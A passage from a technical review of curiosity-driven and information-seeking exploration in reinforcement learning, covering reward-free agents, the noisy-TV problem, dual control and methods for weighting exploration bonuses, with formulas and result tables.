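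In their ablations, which removed or changed one component at a time, G-SAC without the bonus for varied actions settled on a policy too early, and its results varied more between runs. The 2022 version had reported a similar instability. Adding G-SAC's training on real experience to G-Dreamer improved results on the cheetah and the ant but made little difference on the hopper and the walker. The researchers suggest that imagined sequences are less accurate for the cheetah and the ant because those tasks have more hidden quantities to infer from velocities.

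Malekzadeh and Plataniotis took the figures in the last column from another group's study of an agent that sees the full state, so they are not a true upper limit. With velocities only, G-SAC and G-Dreamer beat these figures on the cheetah and the hopper, which may reflect faster learning or differences in setup. On the ant, also with velocities only, G-SAC reached 81% of the full-state figure and G-Dreamer 69%.

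The second version left out the comparison with a reward-free agent, but its abstract still said that reward design becomes optional. The abstract of the 2024 journal version, in *Neural Computation*, leaves out that statement but still says that the method can "effectively solve reward-free problems". The conclusion of the latest preprint still includes the stronger claim that supervisors do not need to define a reward for each task.

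### A reward-free car in a valley

The latest version does add a reward-free experiment, in a much simpler environment. A car sits in a valley and has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out. The agent senses the car's velocity but not its position. The researchers divided the possible combinations of position and velocity into 100 bins and counted how many the car visited. Training lasted 100 episodes, each ending when the car reached the goal or after 1,000 steps.

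Malekzadeh and Plataniotis compared G-SAC, without extrinsic reward, with three other agents that had intrinsic rewards. ICM and RND are rewarded for prediction errors, and VIME for information about the parameters of its world model. Averaged over ten runs, G-SAC and VIME increased their coverage much faster than the other two, and G-SAC did slightly better than VIME. Malekzadeh and Plataniotis say G-SAC did better because it sought information about the car's inferred state, including its position, whereas their adaptation of VIME used observed velocities.

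This is better evidence than episode length. The agent did not receive the coverage score, and nobody had told it which movements would raise the score. The rule for ending episodes did not guide it to the goal either. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) explains that positive rewards suit survival tasks but not tasks that end on success, because finishing cuts off the reward. A car that collects information at every step therefore has a reason to avoid the goal.

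Malekzadeh and Plataniotis treat visiting each bin as a possible task. By that standard, the agent accomplished many tasks without a reward. But passing through a place while exploring differs from going there when asked, and someone would still have to tell the agent which place to reach. The comparison also doesn't include a randomly driving agent, so it shows which intrinsic reward led to the best exploration but not how much any of them helped.

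In a second test, the researchers gave the agent an extra action that replaced an irrelevant number with a new random one. The prediction-error agents explored much less, while G-SAC and VIME were hardly affected. An agent that seeks state information could still be distracted if it can observe the number, because each replacement creates uncertainty that the next observation removes, much as opening a door does in the tiger problem. But the car can drive and replace the number at the same time, so a distracted agent could still cover the valley.

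### Follow-up work

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the 2022 reward-free result by December 2026. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) identifies Malekzadeh and Plataniotis's work as the closest in spirit to its own method, which, unlike theirs, does not depend on a learned world model.

Independent work on related agents gives some reason for caution. *Deconstructing Deep Active Inference* (2024) shows in simulations that the information term commonly used with neural networks can lead an agent to effectively lose information. In that study, the agent that minimised expected free energy failed to explore its environment. The abstract points to the KL divergence in the score, which the agent could keep small by sticking to a single action, and leaves open what the right formula for the information term is.

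## Why does curiosity alone sometimes score well, and when does it fail?

In 2018, agents that never saw the score learned to play many video games. Their intrinsic reward was their prediction error, which is simpler to compute than information gain. This reward works when the surprising parts of an environment lie on the way to success, but it can also draw agents to random noise, which they can't learn to predict.

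### Curiosity as prediction error

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents that predict the result of each action. A neural network $\phi$ first condenses each observation $x_t$ into a list of 512 numbers, called features. A second network $f$ predicts the features of the next observation from the current observation and the action. The intrinsic reward is the squared error of that prediction:

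$$r_t=\big\|f(x_t,a_t)-\phi(x_{t+1})\big\|^2.$$

During training, the agent repeatedly acts for a while, calculates the reward for each step, adjusts its policy to earn more reward, and trains $f$ on the same experience. Predictions improve for whatever the agent does often, so the reward for doing it falls and the agent earns more by trying something else. The agent keeps no belief state, but it sees the last four images together because a single image leaves out information such as the speed of a ball.

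The choice of features determines what counts as a surprise. Agents that predicted raw pixels did badly in every environment, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the error. The researchers tried three kinds of features instead. Random features come from a network whose weights never change. A variational autoencoder learns features from which it can reconstruct the image. Inverse-dynamics features come from a network that learns to infer the agent's action from the observations before and after it. They tend to exclude things the agent can't affect, such as leaves moving in the wind, but they may also exclude something important that the agent can't affect immediately.

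### Playing without the score

The study covered 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two 3D mazes, a juggling task and a four-legged robot. Except in the mazes and a side experiment on sparse rewards, curiosity was the only reward, and the researchers used the game score only to evaluate the agents.

They also removed the signal that marks the end of an episode, to avoid the hidden survival reward described in the previous section. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, an agent can get a high score with only a constant reward of 1 for every step it stays alive. Without the signal, the agent keeps collecting rewards after it loses its last life. The agents still tended to avoid losing that life, because the game then restarts from a beginning they have seen many times and can predict well.

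In 75% of the Atari games, curious agents with inverse-dynamics features scored higher than an agent that acted at random, and those with random features did so in 70%. They were ahead for most of the training in about 71% and 67% of the games, respectively. Random play is easy to beat, but in some games the curious agents did about as well as agents that trained on the score. In Mario, a curious agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies eventually became so long that the game software malfunctioned.

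Some curious agents scored lower than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that either the score had little to do with exploring or the agent explored inefficiently, and they name Atlantis and Ice Hockey as examples. In ordinary Pong, the games grew longer while the score levelled off, because the agent was maximising bounces rather than points.

These agents come close to meeting the standard for replacing a reward, since they never received the score. The score still had some indirect influence, because the researchers used it to compare kinds of features on Mario and eight Atari games, then chose two kinds for the remaining experiments.

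### Novelty on the path to success

Burda and colleagues attribute curiosity's good scores to game designers, who guide players by putting new things in their path. In Breakout, knocking out a brick scores points and complicates the pattern of remaining bricks, which makes the game harder to predict. In Mario, a player who wants to see a new level usually has to finish the current one.

In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) measured how closely intrinsic objectives correlate with success in three Atari games and Minecraft. They recorded 26 combinations of agent and game, then calculated the objectives from the recordings.

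| Correlation with | Entropy of the images seen | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game reward | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Similarity to human play | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

The higher correlations with human play fit the idea that people play these games partly out of curiosity. But the similarity measure is the overlap between the images the agent saw and those human players saw, so an agent that sees very little cannot score well. The recordings also include agents that did nothing. They came last on every measure, which would strengthen all the correlations.

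Outside games, success doesn't always bring anything new. A working thermostat keeps a room at a steady, predictable temperature. A curious controller would earn more reward by letting the temperature swing, at least until it could predict the swings. Failure in a game returns the player to a familiar start, but a household robot that drops a glass creates something new to investigate. If the game designers' choices explain the results, curiosity should do well at tasks like searching a building, where making progress means seeing new things, and badly at tasks like keeping something steady or intact.

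The four-legged robot developed a walking-like gait, which is some evidence that curiosity can be useful outside games. The gait presumably emerged because moving changes what the robot sees more than lying still does. The researchers did not score the robot by distance along the track, because a curious agent is free to walk in any direction.

### A maze without a goal

In *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference*, Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020) report strong performance with sparse rewards, detailed rewards and no rewards. Their agent plans by minimising the KL divergence between the future it predicts and the future it prefers. Millidge and colleagues propose this objective as a replacement for expected free energy. The agent treats reward as one of its observations and prefers high values.

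Only one of their experiments had no reward. A four-legged robot explored a maze for 35 episodes and, averaged over four runs, covered a substantially larger percentage of it than a robot that acted at random. Like the count of bins for the car in the valley, this measures coverage, which would amount to success at a task only if the supervisor wanted the maze searched. The experiment did not include an agent with a different intrinsic reward, so it does not show whether this objective explores better than prediction error.

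The agent's other successes all involved rewards. For example, it drove a car out of a valley within a single episode, but it received a reward for reaching the goal.

### The noisy television

A curious agent can get stuck watching something it will never learn to predict. The standard example is the "noisy TV", a television that shows random images. Even a perfect model cannot predict the next image, so the prediction error never falls to zero and the agent keeps earning a reward for watching.

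Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the last one. An agent without curiosity never found the reward, while agents with both curiosity and the reward typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a TV and an action that changed the channel, learning became drastically slower, although some agents still learned to reach the reward consistently.

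A simpler screen allows an exact comparison with information gain. Suppose it shows heads or tails at random each time the agent presses a button. The coin is fair, but the agent starts out considering every probability of heads, $p$, equally likely. Its expected information gain about $p$ from the next flip, in bits, is

$$IG=H(\text{next flip})-\mathbb{E}\big[h(p)\big],\qquad h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

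where the average is over the agent's current belief about $p$. The table assumes that it has seen equal numbers of heads and tails, so it predicts heads with probability 0.5. It counts heads as 1 and tails as 0. Surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the outcome.

| Flips already seen | Squared prediction error | Surprise (bits) | Information gain about $p$ (bits) |
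|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.0070 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.0007 |

Over the first 1,000 flips, an agent rewarded for its surprise collects about 1,000 bits. An agent rewarded for information about the coin collects only about 3.9 bits, nearly all of it early on, so it soon does better by leaving.

This protection applies to information about parameters. If the hidden state includes the face on the screen, an agent that seeks state information gains one bit from every press, indefinitely, like the tiger agent that keeps opening doors. It will ignore the screen only if its model leaves the face out of the state.

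### Walls that change colour

In *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024) built an agent whose model can leave out observational noise. Before each observation, a neural network predicts its own hidden state as a distribution $p(z_t)$, and after the observation it revises this to $q(z_t)$. The agent's "hidden state curiosity" is the KL divergence between the two.

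The agents explored simulated T-shaped mazes, sensing only their own speed and a coarse image of what was ahead. In one maze, a nearby exit gave a reward of 1, while a more distant exit behind an obstacle gave 0 or 10 with equal probability. In half of the experiments, walls near the worse exit changed colour randomly at every step. The researchers trained 360 agents of each type in each condition and counted how often they chose the better exit in their last ten episodes.

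The changing colours significantly reduced the success of agents curious about prediction errors, and some of these agents circled near the walls. Agents with hidden state curiosity were not significantly harmed in this maze or in a series of three others. This is good evidence that the kind of curiosity matters, because the agents otherwise had the same design. But every agent also received extrinsic rewards, including a penalty for hitting a wall or running out of time. The experiment shows that hidden state curiosity does not distract an agent from a goal, but it did not test what the agent would do without one.

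The way the network learns helps to explain the result. It minimises

$$F=\beta\,D_{KL}\big[q(z_t)\,\|\,p(z_t)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{q(z_t)}\big[\ln p(o_{t+1}\mid z_t)\big],$$

where $\beta$ is a weight that the designer sets. The network gains by predicting the next observation and pays a penalty for revising its hidden state. A wall colour that changes at every step is useless for predicting the next colour, so the network does best to leave it out of the hidden state. Seeing the colour then produces no revision and no curiosity reward.

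A screen that keeps its picture until the next press would be a harder test, because the current picture then helps to predict the next observation. For the coin, remembering the face for one more step reduces the squared error by 0.25, while storing it adds a penalty of $\beta\ln 2$, which is only 0.02 at Tinker and colleagues' setting of $\beta = 0.03$. If squared error measures accuracy, a network with this setting would store the face, and each new flip would again give 0.69 nats of curiosity reward. The researchers acknowledge that it can be hard to choose $\beta$ and the weight on curiosity so that the agent ignores useless noise, and they found their own settings through extensive trial and error.

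### When the estimate of uncertainty is poor

Agents with large neural networks cannot calculate parameter information exactly. A common substitute is to train an ensemble of forward models that start from different random weights, and reward the agent for actions whose outcomes the models predict differently. On the coin screen, all the models should eventually predict 0.5, but until then the agent may earn a reward for noise.

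Another substitute subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) trains a network to predict both the outcome and how variable it is. In a test where an image of the digit 1 was followed by a random digit, the ordinary prediction error stayed high, but the corrected reward fell as low as it did for a predictable image.

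A third approach rewards improvement. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 1991 proposed both prediction error and its reduction as intrinsic rewards. They show that both can be written as

$$r_t=\text{current error}-\text{estimate of the error that will remain after training}.$$

Prediction-error curiosity sets its estimate of the remaining error to zero, which is right only in a world without randomness. Methods that reward improvement use the error after one more training step as the estimate. Bhaskara and Wang train a separate network to make the estimate. For the coin, the current error and the remaining error are both 0.25, so a correct estimate gives a reward of zero. In a small grid world with some random transitions, their agent learned a more accurate world model than agents that followed prediction error or counted visits.

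*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) compared several of these approaches on a car in a valley. The car had an extra action that froze it and replaced its observation with random numbers. The paper's own method rewards improvement, using a second network to estimate the error before the latest round of training. The table gives the percentage of 100 combinations of position and speed that each agent visited, averaged over five runs. The agents could also earn rewards at three random points, so curiosity was not their only incentive.

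| Intrinsic reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in prediction | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60% |
| Prediction error, inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 86% |

The method that explicitly subtracts noise lost more than half of its coverage. In a separate test with digits, Hou and colleagues found that this method needed about 400 steps to stop distinguishing random from predictable transitions, compared with about 150 for their own. An agent can waste a lot of experience before its estimate of the noise becomes accurate.

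Hou and colleagues prove that, under their theorem's assumptions, their reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and is zero exactly when the gain is zero. This does not show that the reward is a monotone indicator of information gain, as they describe it, because the result allows a higher reward without a higher gain.

A poor model can also make an agent leave too soon. Suppose the screen repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, tails. To an agent that remembers only the last face, this looks like a fair coin, because heads and tails are equally likely to follow either face. The agent would stop gaining information and leave, although one that remembered the last two faces could predict every flip.

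Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found a similar problem in an ensemble of three models that predicted how a simulated pusher would move a block. When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual level, but disagreement among the models fell to 0.77 times its usual level. A change of lighting, which had no effect on the block's movement, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. The models used the block's position but not its response to earlier pushes. All three lacked this information, so Khan and Šiljak do not expect a more varied ensemble to fix the problem. They tested disagreement as a warning signal, not as a reward, but a robot rewarded for this kind of disagreement would have more reason to investigate the lights than the floor.

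Curiosity can also lead an agent to learn things that are real but irrelevant. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) compares ways of collecting data for an agent that imitates an expert. Following a reward alone reduced uncertainty about the situations the agent's main policy encountered more efficiently than seeking uncertainty alone did.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent agents with only an intrinsic reward can explore large environments, even with some kinds of noise. Hou and colleagues tested one that used camera images to explore a 3D maze with 2,176 positions. The maze had three versions: one without noise, one with a flickering wall, and one that replaced the camera image with a random photograph when the agent stood still. On average, the agent visited 1,348 positions, 95 more than the next best method. A competing method did slightly better in the version without noise.

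In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) rewarded an agent for reaching situations whose later consequences are hard to predict. They counted how many distinct positions a simulated ant and humanoid reached in mazes, and how many positions a robot arm moved a cube to. Their agent covered more positions than a random agent and three agents with other intrinsic rewards. The humanoid learned to escape from a U-shaped maze by jumping over the wall. Compared with a more recent method, their agent did about as well with the ant, better with the humanoid and worse with the arm.

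An agent with the same intrinsic reward also made progress in Craftax-Classic, a survival game similar to a two-dimensional Minecraft. It unlocked more achievements than agents with competing intrinsic rewards, although none of them was rewarded for achievements. In a separate test, a noisy TV did not reduce its performance. However, Craftax-Classic is still a game where making a tool opens up new things to do, and Mohamed and colleagues leave partially observed settings to future work.

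*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison so far, tested 24 intrinsic objectives with the same kind of world model. The agents explored for one million steps in simulated control tasks and five million in Craftax-Classic. A separate policy then learned the task by practising inside the world model. The task reward trained this policy but did not influence the exploration or the world model.

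Across 25 control tasks, many of these policies matched an agent trained on the task reward from the start. In Craftax-Classic, where the agents saw only images, the best policy reached 51% of the reward-trained agent's score. Simple prediction error did particularly well there, while many objectives based on state entropy or empowerment gave no benefit. These results are strong evidence that curious agents can collect data useful for many tasks before a reward is revealed, but the policies that did the tasks still needed a reward.

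Keller and colleagues also let the agents practise in Craftax-Classic with the task reward for another 500,000 steps. The best agent, which had explored with a reward for finding things that were new both in the current episode and over its lifetime, scored 15.8. An agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 after 500,000 steps and needed about 3.1 million to reach 15.8. The curious agent had already spent five million steps exploring, so exploring first saves steps overall only if the same exploration serves more than one task.

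## How much exploration is worth its cost once there is a goal?

Exploration often takes steps that an agent with a goal could use on the task. The agent may never find the goal if it explores too little, or may leave the goal after finding it if it explores too much. A designer can add a reward bonus for information, but then has to decide how large to make the bonus per bit. The right size depends on the task and changes as the agent learns.

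### Acting in order to learn

Control engineers have long studied this problem. *Dual control theory. I* (Feldbaum, 1960) introduced the term "dual control" for steering a system while also learning how it responds. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) explains the idea with a system that has one unknown number.

Suppose a controller must hold a boat at a buoy. If the boat is $x$ metres away, a thrust $u$ moves it to $x+bu$, and waves add a random push. The controller does not know $b$, but its belief about $b$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If thrust costs nothing, two simple rules are

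$$u_{\text{certain}}=-\frac{x}{\mu},\qquad u_{\text{cautious}}=-\frac{\mu x}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}.$$

The certainty-equivalence rule treats the estimate $\mu$ as correct. The cautious rule minimises the expected squared distance after the next step. With $x=1$, $\mu=0.5$ and $\sigma^2=4$, certainty equivalence gives a thrust of −2. If we ignore the waves, this thrust raises the expected squared distance from 1 to 16. The cautious rule gives a thrust of only −0.12, which lowers the expected squared distance from 1 to 0.94.

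But such a weak thrust reveals almost nothing about $b$. If the waves have a variance of 1, the variance of the belief falls only from 4 to 3.79. A more uncertain controller acts less and so learns less, and in the extreme it does nothing. Control engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon.

A dual controller also considers how its current action will improve later ones. Suppose that $b$ is either 1 or, if the thruster is wired backwards, −1, and that the waves push the boat by a distance drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 metre. The cautious controller never acts, because the expected value of $b$ is zero. A thrust of size $u$, up to 1, reveals the wiring with probability $u$, so it gains $u$ bits of information, but it also adds $u^2$ to the expected squared distance from the buoy. Once the controller knows the wiring, it can cancel the boat's whole distance from the buoy in one step.

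The table gives the thrust that minimises the sum of squared distances over the remaining steps. The last column gives the bonus per bit that would make a controller with no foresight choose the same thrust.

| Steps left | Distance from buoy (m) | Best thrust | Matching bonus per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

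At a distance of one metre, with two steps left, the best thrust reduces the expected total from 3.00 to 2.45. No fixed bonus gives the right thrust in every row, because information is worth more when the boat is far from the buoy and worth nothing on the last step, when there is no time left to use it.

Dual control needs no bonus, because it treats the unknown number as part of the hidden state, and information counts only as far as it reduces later costs. But the solution is hard to compute. Klenske and Hennig note that even the two-step problem has no closed-form solution when the belief about $b$ is a bell curve. They estimated the two-step solution by sampling and knew of no successful solution over longer horizons with continuous states.

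Exact answers exist for some special cases. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) derives one for linear systems with a single input, where the controller knows the system's own dynamics but not the effect of its input. The best policy against worst-case disturbances adds randomness to its actions until it has enough data, then stops exploring and treats its estimates as correct.

Another approach is to measure both aims in the same units. In *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026), a controller searches for an unknown best operating point by minimising the expected squared distance to its estimate of that point plus the expected squared error of the estimate. Both terms are squared distances, so there is no need to convert bits into reward.

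### Caution can look like curiosity

In *Message passing-based inference in an autoregressive active inference agent*, Kouw, Nisslbeck and Nuijten (2025) compared an active inference agent with a standard controller on a simulated robot. Both received noisy readings of the robot's position and had to learn how it moved and park it at a target. The standard controller used full power and arrived sooner on average over ten runs, but struggled to stop on the target. The active inference agent began with very small movements, arrived later and parked closer.

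This looks like an agent that pays for information early and benefits later. However, its score contains both a reward for information and a penalty for outcomes that might miss the target. With $\Sigma$ as the variance of the predicted position and $S$ as the variance of the preference prior, the terms that depend on uncertainty are roughly

$$-\tfrac12\ln\Sigma+\frac{\Sigma}{2S}$$

for each coordinate, and the agent minimises them. They favour more uncertainty only when $\Sigma$ is smaller than $S$. Kouw and colleagues set $S$ to $10^{-6}$, while the sensor noise alone had a variance of $10^{-3}$, so the penalty always outweighed the reward. The agent was therefore avoiding uncertain movements on balance, like the cautious controller. Kouw and colleagues themselves describe its small early movements as a form of caution. The experiment shows that allowing for uncertainty can improve the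 final result, but not that seeking information did so.

### A learned model that measures its own uncertainty

A clearer test removes only the information terms from an agent. In *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) did this on four standard control problems: swinging up a pendulum and keeping it upright, driving a car out of a valley, swinging the tip of a two-jointed arm (the "acrobot") above a line, and swinging up a pole on a moving cart. The agent started each run with no data and an untrained world model.

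The agent observed all the positions and velocities with a noise of 0.01, so little of the true state was hidden from it. This task is much easier than the one in which the walking robot senses only velocities.

The world model has a latent state $x_t$, a list of numbers that the agent learns to use as its own description of the situation. One neural network turns the latent state and action into 32 features $\phi$, and another turns the latent state into 32 features $\psi$. The model predicts

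$$x_t\approx x_{t-1}+W_x^{\top}\phi(x_{t-1},u_t),\qquad y_t\approx W_y^{\top}\psi(x_t),$$

where $u_t$ is the action, $y_t$ is the observation, and both predictions have bell-shaped errors. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the weights $W_x$ and $W_y$ but only a single best estimate of everything inside the two feature networks. This design is called a Bayesian last layer. It works like ordinary linear regression on learned features, so the agent can calculate its uncertainty about the weights directly.

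It can also calculate how much an action should teach it. If the rows of $\Phi$ are the features of all the transitions seen so far, the information gain about $W_x$ is

$$\frac{d}{2}\ln\!\big(1+\phi^{\top}S\,\phi\big),\qquad S=(\alpha I+\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1},$$

where $d$ is the number of latent dimensions and $\alpha$ sets how confident the agent is before it has any data. Nuijten and de Vries set $\alpha$ to 1. For a feature vector of length one, the gain is then 0.35 nats per dimension before the agent has seen anything. After nine identical transitions it is 0.05, and after 99 it is 0.005. A similar formula covers $W_y$.

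This is information about the model's parameters, so it runs out as the agent learns. The gain depends on how much data the agent already has from similar situations, not on how wrong its predictions were.

### Planning through the model

At each step the agent plans 40 steps ahead. It simulates 16 futures, drawing one set of weights from its belief for each, and adds up the cost

$$\ell_t=-r(y_t)-IG_x-IG_y,$$

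where $r$ is the reward and the other terms are the information gains about the two sets of weights. This is the expected free energy derived earlier, with the parts that are constant in this model left out. The simulation is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change to each planned action would change the total cost. It adjusts the plan ten times in the direction that lowers the cost, carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again. Every 100 steps it retrains the model on all its data. It has no learned policy or value function.

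The reward is sparse. It is about −6.9 everywhere except near the goal, where it rises to about 0. When the goal is more than 40 steps away, every plan has the same expected reward, so only the information terms distinguish between them.

### Ten episodes from scratch

Nuijten and de Vries ran each method for ten episodes of 300 to 500 steps and repeated this with ten random seeds. The table shows the average percentage of steps spent at the goal in the tenth episode. PETS is a standard method that plans by sampling action sequences and scoring them with an ensemble of neural networks. Its bonus favors actions whose outcomes the networks predict differently.

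| Problem | Full agent | No information terms | PETS | PETS with best bonus | Best bonus weight | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 75% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 10 | 3% |
| Mountain car | 38% | 0% | 0% | 33% | 1 | 32% |
| Acrobot | 21% | 0% | 3% | 13% | 0.1 | 3% |
| Cart-pole | 89% | 89% | 42% | 42% | 0 | 5% |

Two reinforcement learning methods that train a policy did no better than 30% on any problem. All the methods with a learned model had the same reward function as the full agent. PETS used smaller networks than in its original publication, to match the agent's, so its results may understate its ability.

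The most informative comparison is with the agent that lacks information terms, because it uses the same model and planner as the full agent. On the pendulum and the acrobot, it rated all its plans equally and stayed near its starting point. By the tenth episode, it had visited 0.2% of a grid of possible acrobot states, compared with 17% for the full agent. Random actions did better because they sometimes led to the goal.

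The cart-pole is different because the pole is light. Uniformly random actions swing it through the upright position in half of all episodes, so an agent soon observes the goal without looking for it. After that, the reward is enough to guide the agent, and the information terms add nothing. They were also unnecessary when Nuijten and de Vries replaced the sparse reward with one that increased steadily towards the goal. The agent without them then succeeded in all ten runs on both the pendulum and the cart-pole.

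The mountain-car result is weak evidence of good control. The task usually ends when the car reaches the goal, but here the episode continued. A car that passes the hilltop rolls to the edge of the track and stays there, inside the goal region, unless it drives back. An agent taking random actions reaches the goal in 72% of episodes and spends 32% of all steps there, not much less than the full agent's 38%. The full agent had spent 66% of its steps there in its second episode. That share fell because the reward peaks on the slope below the hilltop, and the agent learned to try to stop there instead of staying at the edge.

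Nuijten and de Vries originally planned to count successful runs but switched to the percentage of steps after seeing the results, because random actions met the acrobot's success criterion in most episodes. By the original measure, the full agent succeeded in all ten runs on every problem, while the agent without information terms succeeded only on the cart-pole. The full agent's advantage over PETS with a bonus was no longer significant on the acrobot, but it became significant on the mountain car after ten more runs.

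### The weight moves into the preference

Nuijten and de Vries show that the scale of the preference prior sets the weight on information, as in the earlier example of the robot and the sign, even though no such weight is visible in the cost $\ell_t$. If the preference is proportional to $e^{r(y)/\tau}$, then $\tau$ acts as the weight. They set it to 1, and write in their discussion that the agent needs "no exploration weight".

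The practical advantage is that one choice worked on all four problems, whereas the best bonus for PETS ranged from 0 to 10. (An appendix swaps the best weights for the pendulum and the mountain car.) Both of the larger weights, 1 and 10, made PETS fail on the cart-pole in all six runs. Nuijten and de Vries also varied $\tau$ on three of the problems, with six runs of each setting:

| $\tau$ | Pendulum | Mountain car | Cart-pole |
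|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 79% | 30% | 85% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 47% | 88% |
| 1 | 71% | 33% | 90% |
| 3 | 66% | 28% | 77% |
| 10 | 53% | 40% | 52% |

Every run succeeded for values from 0.1 to 1. At 10, only four of six pendulum runs and two of six cart-pole runs succeeded, because the other agents kept exploring instead of staying at the goal.

A rough calculation explains why the range is so wide. After the first episode on the pendulum, the median information gain about the transition weights was 0.105 nats in states the agent had not visited and 0.038 in states it had. Over a 40-step plan, the difference adds up to about 2.7 nats. A single step at the goal is worth 6.9. With $\tau=1$, information gain therefore determines the plan until a simulated future reaches the goal, at which point the reward outweighs it. With $\tau=10$, the same exploration is worth 27 nats, or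 about four steps at the goal.

The balance also shifts toward the goal by itself as the model improves. By the tenth episode, the information terms contributed only about 0.03 nats per step. In runs of 100 episodes, the agent's performance did not decline, and on the pendulum it rose from 73% in the tenth episode to 82% over the last ten.

The four problems share the same form of reward, with a gap of 6.9 between the goal and everywhere else, so it is less surprising that one scale suits them all. Nuijten and de Vries expect the best scale to change on larger problems, because information gains grow with the number of latent and observed dimensions but the preference does not. The planner also counts the information in an unfamiliar region again for every step it plans to spend there. This double counting, described earlier, inflates the value of exploring by an amount that depends on the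 length of the plan.

### A collision the model cannot learn

When Nuijten and de Vries put walls on the track close to the cart, no method, including their agent, succeeded in any of six runs. The world model is smooth and assumes the same noise everywhere, so it cannot represent a cart that hits a wall and stops abruptly. Steps with collisions made up 18% of the data but accounted for 62% of the error in the cart's predicted velocity.

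More curiosity would not necessarily help. When the features are fixed, each collision adds data and lowers the information gain, even if the next prediction is just as bad. The agent can therefore stop exploring the wall without learning to predict what happens there, much like the ensemble whose members all made the same wrong prediction for a slippery floor.

The agent also depends on a supervisor's reward. Nuijten and de Vries gave it the function $r$, so it could recognise the goal in any imagined observation before reaching it. It still had to learn which actions led there. Its success shows that seeking information can make a sparse reward sufficient, so the supervisor need not add intermediate rewards, but it does not show that an agent can do without the reward.

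### Letting the agent adjust the weight

Most methods add an exploration bonus to the reward. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that designers usually set the bonus's weight by hand and keep it fixed, although the best balance may differ between tasks, stages of training and even states. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a bonus that doesn't fade can also distort the final policy. A simple remedy is to reduce the weight on a schedule, which *Sample-efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL* (2025) describes along with automatic tuning.

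The automatic method comes from Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MaxInfoRL*. Their agent chooses a policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)-\alpha_1\ln\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha_2 I(s,a)\big],\qquad I(s,a)=\sum_j\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{\sigma_j^2(s,a)}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

Here $Q$ is the expected return after an action, $\alpha_1$ is the weight on varied actions, and $\alpha_2$ is the weight on information. An ensemble predicts the next state and the reward, $\sigma_j^2$ is its disagreement about the $j$-th predicted quantity, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The formula closely resembles the one for the Bayesian last layer, but this agent also has to learn the reward function, so finding out what earns reward counts as information.

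The agent sets $\alpha_2$, the weight on the information bonus, by comparing its current policy with a copy that changes more slowly. $\alpha_2$ rises when the current policy is expected to gain less information than the slow copy and falls when it is expected to gain more. As the ensemble's predictions converge, the information term shrinks for both policies, so the bonus can fade even if $\alpha_2$ does not fall.

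Sukhija and colleagues tested MaxInfoRL on tasks that penalize large actions, and it did best of the methods they compared. Agents that explore at random often settle for doing nothing on such tasks, because they are penalized for moving before they find out what movement can achieve. Soft actor-critic struggled, especially on the cart-pole and a walking robot. Adding a bonus with a fixed weight also gave poor results. An earlier automatic method, which requires the agent to earn at least as much reward as one without a bonus, did poorly too because it soon reduced the weight on information to zero. Agents that explored for the first quarter of training and then switched to the reward did better, but Sukhija and colleagues had tuned the length of that phase by hand.

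It also matched or beat the other methods on standard control tasks, each with five runs, including a simulated humanoid with a 67-dimensional state. It usually outperformed soft actor-critic, except in learning to stand, where it was slightly slower. Standing still requires little exploration, so the bonus could help less.

The tuning rule removes a number that the designer would otherwise have to choose for each task. But it only compares the policy with a recent version of itself, and does not estimate how much reward the information will later bring. It would not reproduce the boat's table, where the value of information drops to zero on the last step. The formal setting also assumes that the agent sees the true state, although the method got good results from camera images too.

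### Showing the agent what success looks like

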